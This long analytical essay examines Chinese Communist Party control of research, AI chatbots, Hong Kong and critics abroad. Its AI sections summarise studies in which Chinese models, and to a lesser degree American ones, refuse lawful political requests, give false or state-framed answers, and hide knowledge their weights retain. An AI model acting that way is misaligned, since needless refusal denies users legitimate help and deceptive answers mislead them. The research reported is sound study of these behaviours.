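Chinese scientists have overtaken American ones on several measures. The Nature Index, which counts papers in leading natural-science and health journals and divides the credit among their authors, gave China the equivalent of about 32,000 papers in 2024 and the United States about 22,000. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China led in highly cited research in 57 of 64 critical technologies between 2019 and 2023. Citation counts overstate the research strength of a large country whose researchers cite one another, but China has also built a space station and landed a rover on the far side of the Moon.

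This record is hard to reconcile with the old expectation that authoritarian control stifles innovation. Bequelin points out that China's economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s with very little of the social restraint on the state that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson consider necessary for lasting development.

Most chemists and engineers never need to contradict the Party, which probably explains much of this success. Party control harms research that touches on politics. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague publish the genome of the new coronavirus without official permission, and the next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". That spring, universities told researchers that papers on the virus's origin needed approval from the central government. Control of the natural sciences seems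 to do little harm in ordinary years, but it could do great harm in an emergency.

Social science also has practical uses for a state. In 2024 Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disappeared from public view after reportedly criticising Xi's economic management in a private chat group. Other economists will have noticed, so the leadership is likely to get more cautious advice.

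AI could further reduce the harm that political control does to the natural sciences, because a model can be excellent at chemistry without discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. By mid-2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. AI would help less in economics or public health, where the Party may not want to hear the true answer.

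### The test a chatbot must pass

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold core socialist values and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines unity and stability (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed this process, bringing the total to 302.

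In February 2024 a government standards committee set out how companies should test their models. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and when testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Companies also need two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

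The limit on refusals means a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics. The model has to give acceptable answers to questions about China's political system, so companies have a reason to teach their models the official account.

The regulator also checks models after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

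### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist.

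The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that their study cannot show that it did. ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may partly explain why it refused less.

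Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it directed the user to official channels.

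The models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 24% of pro-government requests to state an opinion and 54% of those to mobilise others. King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern among human censors. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, and those censors mostly left such criticism alone. About 95% of the time, three of the four models could correctly classify this criticism as harmless to public order, in the narrow sense that it didn't mobilise anyone. A failure to recognise it as harmless therefore doesn't explain their refusals.

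Liu and colleagues suggest that companies make their models refuse too much because the state may punish them for letting through forbidden content but not for blocking permitted content. They think the Party loses information as a result, since rulers learn what has gone wrong from the criticism they tolerate. With a chatbot the loss is only partial, because the company's servers can still record the questions the model refuses to answer.

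American models show a weaker version of the same pattern. In the study by Liu and colleagues, they refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, nearly all American. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that on average these models refused to write political criticism 34% of the time for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Ordinary corporate caution about breaking local laws may therefore explain some of what Chinese models do, but it probably does not explain the very large gap for requests set in China.

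### From refusal to the official answer

When a model refuses to answer, the user can at least see that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for censorship that is harder to notice. They showed nine models 200 politically sensitive pictures and checked whether the descriptions followed the Chinese government's account. A model could follow that account by describing the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks as a military parade.

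Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing became more common. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of such framing in every model, including the two that were not Chinese. The Qwen generations differ in size and design, so the trend may have several causes. But one would expect this trend from companies that must pass a test that limits refusals.

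The state can also influence a model through its training data, before anyone trains the model to censor. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial American models answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The study traces part of this difference to text that the state scripts or selects for newspapers and an official app. In one large public collection of training data, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched such text, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents naming political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

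Waight and colleagues then trained a small American model on 6,400 articles the state had scripted. The retrained model gave a more favourable answer about the government than the original almost 80% of the time. After much more of this training, it denied that China was an autocracy and cited "people's democracy". Models may absorb propaganda simply because governments publish so much of it for free.

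### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy. People can also use the same models through an app or website, where the company can add filters. Those filters affect only people who use that service, while censorship trained into the weights comes with every copy of the model.

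Some of the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is built into the model's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 censored them even when the researchers ran it privately. In 97% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model censored only about 13% of the same questions, so the company's choices in building R1 evidently affected how much it censored.

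Hosted services can block more than the underlying model does. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages to some sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped the prompts before they reached the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that some services ended conversations and deleted them. Their main study used developer access, so its figures may understate the blocking that ordinary users in China experience.

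### What the models still know

The strongest reason to doubt that the Party can control what AI teaches is that Chinese companies train their models on text from the whole world. A model needs a lot of English text to be good at science, and that text includes plenty about Tiananmen. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong but occasionally gave correct ones. The models were also nearly as good as an uncensored model at judging which of their own answers were false, which shows that they retained the suppressed knowledge.

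*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this by comparing R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes before them. On nearly all of the 99 most heavily censored topics, the reasoning contained many more of the relevant terms than the answer did.

PJ Media, an American conservative site, compares open Chinese models to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied by hand or machine, and argues that the Party cannot control models that anyone can download and alter. This is a fair point about users abroad and technically skilled people in China. But most people will use whatever assistant is on their phone and cannot see what it leaves out, whereas Soviet readers of samizdat knew the text was forbidden. Casademunt and colleagues also found that no method they tried removed every false answer.

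Companies could also train future models on filtered text. Thorough filtering would be hard, because facts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown appear in novels, biographies and scientists' obituaries as well as histories. A state with enormous computing power could still try, and could keep a model trained on more complete text for its own officials. For decades, the Party has similarly given senior officials internal news reports that the public cannot read.

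### Learning from a censored teacher

None of these studies measured what people come to believe after years of using such models, but an older experiment offers a clue. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free software for getting past the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Nearly half never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. But when the researchers rewarded some students for reading this news, those students kept reading it after the rewards stopped and became more critical of the government.

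So the Firewall works partly because few people look for what it hides, and a little encouragement can change that. An honest AI tutor could encourage students to look every day. If a fifteen-year-old asked it why a street in Ürümqi was full of police in 2017, she might learn about the camps, ask who had warned about them, and hear about Ilham Tohti. A tutor trained to pass the government's test might instead give her a fluent paragraph on terrorism and suggest a question about tourism, and she would have no reason to think she had missed anything.

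Pan and Xu expect censored answers to do the most harm to people who know least about politics, since well-informed people often ask sensitive questions only to test the system. Censorship can also affect ordinary requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. Better models will make fewer mistakes like this, so people will have one fewer way to notice the censorship.

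An assistant that people use to think and write could affect more than their knowledge of history. Someone drafting a petition, translating a foreign article or planning a meeting might find the software worse at some tasks than others and give those tasks up without reading a banned book or meeting a censor. The Party could let a student learn more mathematics, medicine and engineering than any Chinese student before her while making it much harder for her to put a political objection into words. It is unclear whether such a society could still change its moral views in the longer run.

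## Hong Kong under Party control

Until 2020, students in Hong Kong could study the ideas that Document No. 9 tells officials to resist, read arguments for them in local newspapers, and march in support of them. The city is a former British colony of about 7.5 million people on China's southern coast. It was rich and had independent courts, a free press and partly free elections when the Party took control of its politics. Journalists, lawyers and diplomats recorded the takeover, so it is the best-documented case of the Party gaining control of an open society.

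### What China promised

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand Hong Kong back on 1 July 1997. China promised that for the next 50 years the city would run its own affairs, apart from defence and foreign policy, and keep its capitalist economy and independent courts. It also promised freedom of speech, the press, assembly, association and belief, and the right to strike. China's legislature wrote these promises into the Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution. The Party calls the arrangement "one country, two systems".

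The promise of democracy was weaker. The Declaration promised an elected legislature but not equal votes, and it let Beijing appoint the chief executive, who heads the city's government. The Basic Law made universal suffrage an "ultimate aim". Britain had allowed no direct elections to the legislature until 1991. After 1997, therefore, Hong Kong had an elected opposition that could criticise and obstruct the government but had no real chance of replacing it.

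The opposition could still block government plans through street protests. Article 23 of the Basic Law requires Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. The government withdrew its bill in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it. In 2012 it shelved a plan for patriotic "national education" in schools after more protests.

In 2019 the government proposed a law that would have let it send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Enormous peaceful marches followed. Later, some protesters threw petrol bombs, wrecked stations and beat people who disagreed with them, and one set a man on fire. Police arrested at least 10,279 people. That November the democrats won more than 80% of the seats on the district councils, with record turnout.

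### How the opposition disappeared

Beijing responded on 30 June 2020 with the National Security Law, which Hong Kong's legislature never voted on. It created four crimes (secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces), with sentences of up to life in prison. The chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, and the cases can be tried without a jury. Beijing also opened a security office in the city, and local courts have no control over it.

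Two weeks later, about 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary to choose opposition candidates for the legislature. The organisers hoped to win a majority, block the budget and force the chief executive to resign, a route the Basic Law provides. Prosecutors charged 47 of the people involved with conspiracy to commit subversion. Thirty-one pleaded guilty, and judges convicted 14 of the others and acquitted two. In November 2024 the 45 received prison sentences of between four and ten years. By the end of 2025, 14 of them had finished their terms, according to the British foreign ministry's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (FCDO, 2026). In August 2026 a court let 11 of the rest take their case to Hong Kong's top court. Beijing can override whatever that court decides, as the blogger biglychee points out in *In the courts* (2026).

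In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules. The legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, but the number the public elects directly fell from 35 to 20. A committee vets every candidate after the national security police check them, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. No pro-democracy candidate has stood since. Turnout in December 2025 was 31.9%, although the government gave voters cards for free museum entry and shopping vouchers.

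The new legislature does sometimes defy the government. In September 2025 it voted 71 to 14 against a bill to register same-sex partnerships, which the government had introduced because the top court had ordered it to recognize such partnerships in some form. The bill's opponents said the vote proved they were not a rubber stamp. It does show some independence, but on a bill that did not affect the Party's hold on power.

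Newspapers and unions closed just as quickly. Police raided Apple Daily, the main pro-democracy newspaper, and arrested its executives, and the authorities froze its money. It printed its last edition in June 2021. The news site Stand News closed that December after a similar raid. The teachers' union, with about 95,000 members, had disbanded in August, and the independent trade union confederation had voted to dissolve in October. No court ordered the unions to close, but their leaders could see what was happening to other organisations, and state media had begun to attack the unions. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, survived without seats until December 2025, when 117 of the 121 members at a meeting voted to disband it.

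Workers can still bargain over ordinary grievances. In September 2025 about 180 workers protested at a Coca-Cola plant after it dismissed a driver. Police declared the gathering unauthorised, but the company's union reached an agreement that day.

In March 2024 Hong Kong's legislature finally passed the city's Article 23 law, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, by a unanimous vote 11 days after receiving the bill. By the end of 2025 police had arrested at least 40 people under it. One was a university student who handed out flyers after a fire in the district of Tai Po killed at least 168 people in November 2025. The flyers made four demands, including an independent inquiry. Three days after the arrest, the chief executive announced an independent review, evidently accepting that people were right to want answers even though the government had treated organising to demand them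 as sedition. The review was not the full commission of inquiry that the student wanted.

### Bounties, schools and universities

Hong Kong has also pursued people who left. By the end of 2025 police had issued warrants for 34 people overseas, with rewards of HK$200,000 (about $26,000) or HK$1 million for information leading to their arrest. The government has cancelled the passports of some of them and made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to give them money or rent them property. Police have questioned relatives of at least seven exiles, and prosecutors charged one activist's father over withdrawing cash from an insurance policy in her name. In a Party-led world where fewer countries were willing to refuse the Party's requests, exiles like these would have far fewer places to go.

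The patriotic education that protesters stopped in 2012 now starts in kindergarten, where cartoon characters teach national security. From 2027 the senior history course will include the founding of the Party. All eight publicly funded universities have signed agreements to follow the central government's "advice and guidance", according to local media. Hong Kong's universities are still freer than mainland ones, but they are now subject to some of the same instructions.

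### How many people, and for what

By June 2025 police had arrested 332 people for national security offences, and courts had convicted at least 165. Far more people went to court over the 2019 protests. According to the Correctional Services Department's *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2026-27* (2026), the city's prisons held 292 people in connection with the protests or national security on 1 March 2026. Of these, 181 were held for rioting and 63 for breaking one of the two security laws.

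Officials argue that these numbers are small. Beijing's white paper *Hong Kong* (State Council Information Office, 2026) says that by January 2026 prosecutors had charged 98 people under the 2020 law and courts had convicted 78, and that national security cases were less than 0.2% of all criminal cases. A speaker quoted by China Daily (2026) compared the Hong Kong figures with 2,138 convictions after the 2011 London riots and 1,126 after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

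The comparison is misleading, because those convictions were mostly for taking part in a riot, which Hong Kong counts separately. Many people convicted under the security law had published articles, organised a vote or lobbied foreign governments. The small number is also less reassuring because it included most of the opposition's leaders. The Party did not need AI to make a political movement disappear. Fewer than a hundred people were charged under the law, and there is no evidence that Chinese troops left their barracks.

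Arrests have not fallen since the opposition disappeared. They averaged about 66 a year over the first five years, and there were 69 in 2025. The targets have become less prominent, and now include a teenager who wrote slogans in a public toilet and the operators of a pancake shop. *'Hong Kong Alliance' fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed* (Chen, 2026), a state media report, quotes experts who say that nearly all the serious cases are now over. If so, the next few years will show whether the police make fewer arrests or keep finding smaller cases.

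### Jimmy Lai and the vigil organisers

Jimmy Lai, a clothing tycoon and British citizen, founded the newspaper Apple Daily in 1995. After a 156-day trial, three judges convicted him in December 2025 of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious articles. In their 855-page judgment, they said he "was not on trial for his political views", but concluded that his sole aim was the Party's downfall. They ruled that asking foreigners for sanctions is a crime even if none follow, and that the request can be indirect or implied. In February 2026, when Lai was 78, they sentenced him to 20 years, the longest sentence so far under the national security law.

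Weeks later, an appeal court threw out Lai's separate fraud conviction, which concerned one of his firms using office space rented by his newspaper. The judges called the trial court's reasoning "unsupportable", according to Associated Press' *A Hong Kong Court Quashes Fraud Conviction of Ex-Media Mogul Jimmy Lai* (2026). Lai stayed in prison. On 30 November the government asked a court to confiscate over HK$120 million (about $15 million) of his assets, as Associated Press' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports. His lawyer argued that this would be an extra punishment that the law doesn't allow, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026), and the judges promised a ruling within six months. Britain's prime minister has raised Lai's case with Xi. Foreign pressure has not freed him, though American pressure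 apparently helped to free the pastor Ezra Jin.

The Hong Kong Alliance case matters for a forecast because judges trained in English common law accepted the mainland principle that peacefully seeking a different government is subversion. Every June until 2020, the group led a candlelit vigil for the people killed in Beijing in 1989, and one of its slogans called for an end to one-party dictatorship. In August 2026 a court convicted two of its former leaders, Chow Hang-tung and Lee Cheuk-yan, of inciting subversion, and a third had already pleaded guilty. The judges agreed that the group had never advocated violence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), but held that the slogan was unlawful because China's constitution establishes the Party's permanent rule. The three were sentenced to between five and just over seven years in prison (Hürriyet Daily News' *Hong Kong sentences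 Tiananmen activists to between 5 and 7 years* (2026)).

In November the activist Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenager in the protests of 2012 and 2014, received a ten-year prison sentence for collusion, according to The Standard's *Chris Tang strongly condemns foreign attacks after Joshua Wong's 10-year sentence* (2026). He was already in prison as one of the 47.

Courts still rule against the police in some cases. In March 2025 the top court quashed an earlier conviction of Chow's because prosecutors had relied on heavily redacted evidence. That September a jury acquitted seven people of a terrorism charge over a bomb plot, though it convicted three of them of another bombing offence. A police superintendent then said the police would use national security law in similar future cases, which would let them avoid a jury.

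### What the Party left alone

Outside politics, Hong Kong works much as it did. It has its own freely convertible currency and its own customs and trade policy. Companies pay at most 16.5% tax on profits, and there is no sales tax. The FCDO, which strongly criticises Hong Kong's record on political rights, finds no evidence of government interference in civil and commercial cases. Hong Kong is outside the Great Firewall, so people can use Google, Wikipedia and foreign news sites, though police have had a few sites blocked, and a court banned the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong" in 2024.

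Hong Kong's economy shrank in 2019, 2020 and 2022, mostly because of the pandemic and partly because of the protests, but it grew by 3.5% in 2025. Companies raised more money by listing shares in Hong Kong that year than anywhere else. In the first nine months of 2026 they raised over HK$388 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to a government statement published by the news site HK01.

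Many people left anyway. Britain opened a special visa route in January 2021 for Hong Kongers with a form of British nationality, and by September 2025 it had granted more than 230,000 visas, equal to about 3% of Hong Kong's population. Arrivals from mainland China have largely replaced the people who left. The departures have probably made the city easier to govern, since the people who most objected to Party control were among the most likely to leave.

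Business in Hong Kong is not securely separate from politics either, and property is safe only as long as its owner and its use don't interest the Party. Independent news outlets have faced simultaneous tax audits, including one that lasted 20 months over an alleged shortfall of about $390. When the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison tried to sell its ports around the world to a group of foreign buyers, it needed approval from mainland regulators, and a Chinese state shipping company reportedly wanted a veto over how the ports were run.

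### Order restored, or a treaty broken

According to Beijing's white paper, foreign forces and local agitators attempted a "color revolution" in 2019, the city government lost control, and Beijing had to fill a gap in national security legislation that Hong Kong had left open since 2003. The white paper credits the resulting law with restoring safety and prosperity. The violence of 2019 was real and frightened many residents, but the pandemic had emptied the streets months before the law existed, so it is hard to say how much of the calm the law produced. The white paper also describes the democrats' victory in the 2019 district elections as part of an attempt to seize power, so the Party treated winning an election as the same kind of threat as throwing petrol bombs.

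Britain has said since 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. The Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) replies that the Declaration was essentially about returning sovereignty to China and gives Britain no right to interfere. The text gives Britain no power to supervise the city, but it does contain China's promises about free speech and the press, which China can break even if nobody has the power to enforce them.

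The Hong Kong government's best reply is that Britain does similar things. It says in its statement that British police had arrested nearly 4,000 people under security and terrorism laws by June 2026, mostly for supporting one banned group. That gives Britons a fair reason to worry about their own laws, but they can vote out the government that banned the group, and their newspapers can campaign against the ban.

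### How far the case carries over

Hong Kong was unusually easy to take over. China already had sovereignty, a garrison and the legal power to reinterpret the Basic Law. The city's police and civil servants mostly stayed in their jobs and obeyed, and many of its richest families had cooperated with Beijing for decades. Beijing would find fewer people willing to enforce its rule in a country that had never been part of China, and it would need such people until machines could do their work.

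The Party would probably also demand less of foreigners than of Hong Kongers. It regards Hong Kongers as Chinese and expects them to be patriots, so the city's kindergartens teach national security. It would have little reason to expect Brazilians to be patriotic about China. For two decades it let Hong Kong largely govern itself and stepped in when it feared losing control, and it might treat a dependent country the same way. It would be least likely to tolerate organised criticism of the Party itself. Under the 2020 national security law, Hong Kong already claims jurisdiction over offences committed anywhere in the world, even by people who have never lived there.

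Commerce probably explains some of what survived. Chinese companies raise foreign money through Hong Kong, and investors want independent commercial courts and uncensored news. But commerce did not protect political freedom. The Party kept restricting it even after the United States ended the city's special trade status and imposed sanctions on its leaders in 2020, and the banks stayed.

If AI made the Party rich, it might not need foreign investors. It could still leave shops, low taxes and private homes alone, since they do it little harm and it allows private business on the mainland too. The open internet would be in more danger because it lets 7.5 million people read everything the Party hides from the rest of the country. The Party probably tolerates it mainly because foreign businesses need it.

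## Populations outside China

The Party's leaders say they do not want to rule other nations. They count Taiwan as part of China, so this assurance does not cover the island's 23 million people, whom the Party has never governed. For everyone else, Xi speaks of a "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase that went into the Party's charter in 2017 and China's constitution in 2018.

### What the Party offers other countries

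Xi has given the phrase some content through four initiatives. The Global Development Initiative of 2021 offers poorer countries aid and investment. The Global Security Initiative of 2022 criticises military blocs, and the Global Civilisation Initiative of 2023 asks governments not to impose their values on others. In September 2025 Xi added a Global Governance Initiative, which starts from the principle that states are equally sovereign.

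These promises are mostly to governments. A president who signs up can hope for loans without being lectured about elections, but his critics gain nothing they could use against him.

In October 2017 Xi told the Party congress that China's path gave "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. Two months later he told visiting foreign politicians that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it. The two statements are compatible, since a government can advertise a model without forcing it on anyone.

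China takes a similar approach to AI. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and called for AI to stay under human control (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). He also asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, according to the state news service ECNS (2026), going further than China's domestic plans for AI.

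*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report that urges Washington to do more about Chinese AI, points out that Beijing's proposals make state sovereignty the organising principle of AI governance. This principle would appeal to a small country worried about American dominance, but it would also leave every government free to decide what AI may do to its own people.

### All under heaven

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a more ambitious world order. In *The Tianxia System* (2005) and later books he revives *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", which he traces to the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago. Zhao thinks modern politics goes wrong by starting from separate states, each of which sees outsiders as possible enemies. He wants a world order with nobody outside it, whose members would first reduce the harm they can do one another and look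 for changes that benefit all of them.

The Party has not adopted Zhao's theory. Zhao says the order he proposes would belong to everyone, but the political scientist William Callahan argued in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that it would replace one hegemony with another. Callahan noted that Zhao wants rulers to learn what people want by closely observing social trends, not by holding elections. AI that monitored everyone would be very good at this. Dissidents would also have nowhere to flee in a world with no outside, so the Party's insistence on sovereign states may be safer for its critics than Zhao's kinder-sounding theory.

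### Critics who have left China

The Party already practices transnational repression, a state's coercion of critics or diaspora members who live abroad. Freedom House's *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) counts 1,375 physical incidents, such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations, by 54 governments between 2014 and 2025. China was responsible for 319 of them, more than any other country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens*. The count leaves out threats made online or to relatives in China, which are probably much more common.

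In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy foreign minister said this had helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". If Freedom House counted each man separately, they made up most of the 48 unlawful deportations it recorded worldwide that year, so a single government's decision can change the figures a great deal.

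China has also sent police abroad, or recruited people there to help them. *Patrol and Persuade*, a December 2022 report by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, listed at least 102 Chinese "overseas police service centres" in 53 countries. Some had helped persuade people to return to China. Chinese officials claimed to have persuaded 230,000 people to return in little more than a year. That number is a poor guide to the pursuit of dissidents, because it came from a campaign against telephone fraud, and Radio Free Asia's *China runs illegal police operations on foreign soil via 'overseas service centers'* reports that some 54,000 of them returned from Myanmar alone.

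The best evidence about one of these stations comes from a trial in New York. In May 2026 a jury convicted Lu Jianwang, an American citizen, of acting as an illegal Chinese agent and destroying evidence. *Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) reports that he helped run a station in Manhattan's Chinatown and that his police contact in China asked him to find a democracy advocate who had moved to the United States. The jury acquitted him of conspiracy. His lawyers argued that he was a well-meaning community leader who had made a bureaucratic mistake (Newsday, 2026), and Beijing called the charges "fabricated" (TVB News, *New York man convicted of operating Chinese spy outpost*, 2026). Prosecutors agreed that Lu had started by helping people renew their driving licences, so a station that provides a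 useful service can also give the police someone to ask when they want to find a critic.

In the same month a British court convicted two people, a British immigration officer and a man who worked at Hong Kong's trade office in London, of spying on Hong Kong dissidents. Prosecutions like this make repression riskier in countries with independent courts.

Freedom House recommends defining transnational repression as an offence against people with a national connection to the state responsible. Its figures are therefore little evidence of how China treats foreigners without such a connection.

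### Punishing foreigners for what they say

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the next few months China put tariffs or informal bans on Australian barley, wine, beef, coal and lobsters. That November its embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, including unfriendly reporting by Australian media and government funding for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. China was objecting to what Australians wrote in their own country. The pressure mostly failed, because exporters found other buyers and China needed Australia's iron ore. China had lifted nearly all the barriers by the end of 2024.

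Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in 2021 with "Taiwanese" in its name, where most countries insist on "Taipei". China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Lithuania, which sent only about 1% of its exports to China, kept the name.

Companies have often given in more quickly. In 2018 Marriott dismissed a hotel worker in Nebraska who had used a company account to "like" a post from a group that supports Tibetan independence. In 2019 Daryl Morey, who managed the Houston Rockets basketball team, posted a message supporting the Hong Kong protesters. Chinese state television stopped showing NBA games, and the league's commissioner said Chinese officials had asked for Morey's dismissal. Beijing denied this, and Morey kept his job.

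Most of these cases involved Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang or Hong Kong. The Australian dispute is an important exception, because the proposed inquiry threatened the Party's reputation rather than its territory. Judging by these cases, what a foreigner talks about matters more than his tone, and a Brazilian who says Chinese cars are badly made would not face retaliation.

### Selling surveillance

The political scientist Sheena Greitens found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing technology since 2008. The buyers included mayors in democracies, and in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) she stresses that many buyers wanted it for ordinary purposes such as controlling crime and traffic.

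*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases.

It isn't clear how much of that decline the cameras caused, since a government frightened by protests might have become more repressive anyway. But the study suggests that China can strengthen other autocracies by selling a good product to rulers who want it, even if it isn't trying to convert anyone. Open Chinese models with political censorship built into their weights could similarly spread the Party's version of events.

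### War and pressure at sea

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. Every other permanent member of the UN Security Council has fought wars since. China's navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a disputed reef in 1988, and at least 24 soldiers died when Chinese and Indian troops fought on the border in 2020, but neither clash grew into a war.

In the South China Sea, China claims most of the water and has built military bases on reefs that its neighbours also claim. A tribunal in The Hague rejected the legal basis for much of the claim in 2016, and China ignored the ruling. Its coastguard rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them. In 2025 Chinese warships held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea, between Australia and New Zealand. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs*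 treats those exercises as a sign that China is increasingly willing to use its armed forces to send political messages. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, but the exercises did take place far from any territory China claims.

China may have avoided war because it prefers peace, or because the American navy makes war too dangerous. Its record fits both explanations, so it does not show what China would do if the navy no longer deterred it.

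### Taiwan

Taiwan is the nearest test of how the Party would rule an unwilling population. It has elected its presidents since 1996. In surveys by National Chengchi University, about 60% of people in Taiwan call themselves only Taiwanese, and about 2% only Chinese. Chinese law has authorised "non-peaceful means" of unification since 2005.

Puma Shen, a legislator in Taiwan's governing party, co-founded an organisation that teaches civilians what to do if China attacks. In October 2024 Beijing banned him and his family from China, and the following June it imposed sanctions on his father's company. On 28 October 2025 police in the Chinese city of Chongqing opened a criminal investigation into him for alleged separatism. It was the first such case against a sitting Taiwanese lawmaker, according to Hope, Cheung and colleagues (2025) in *China Brief*. A US congressional commission quoted in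 Taipei Times' *China escalating use of lawfare against Taiwan* (2026) saw the case as an escalation from sanctions to prosecution. In 2024 China's courts, prosecutors and security ministries issued guidelines that allow trials in absentia for separatism and the death penalty for the worst cases.

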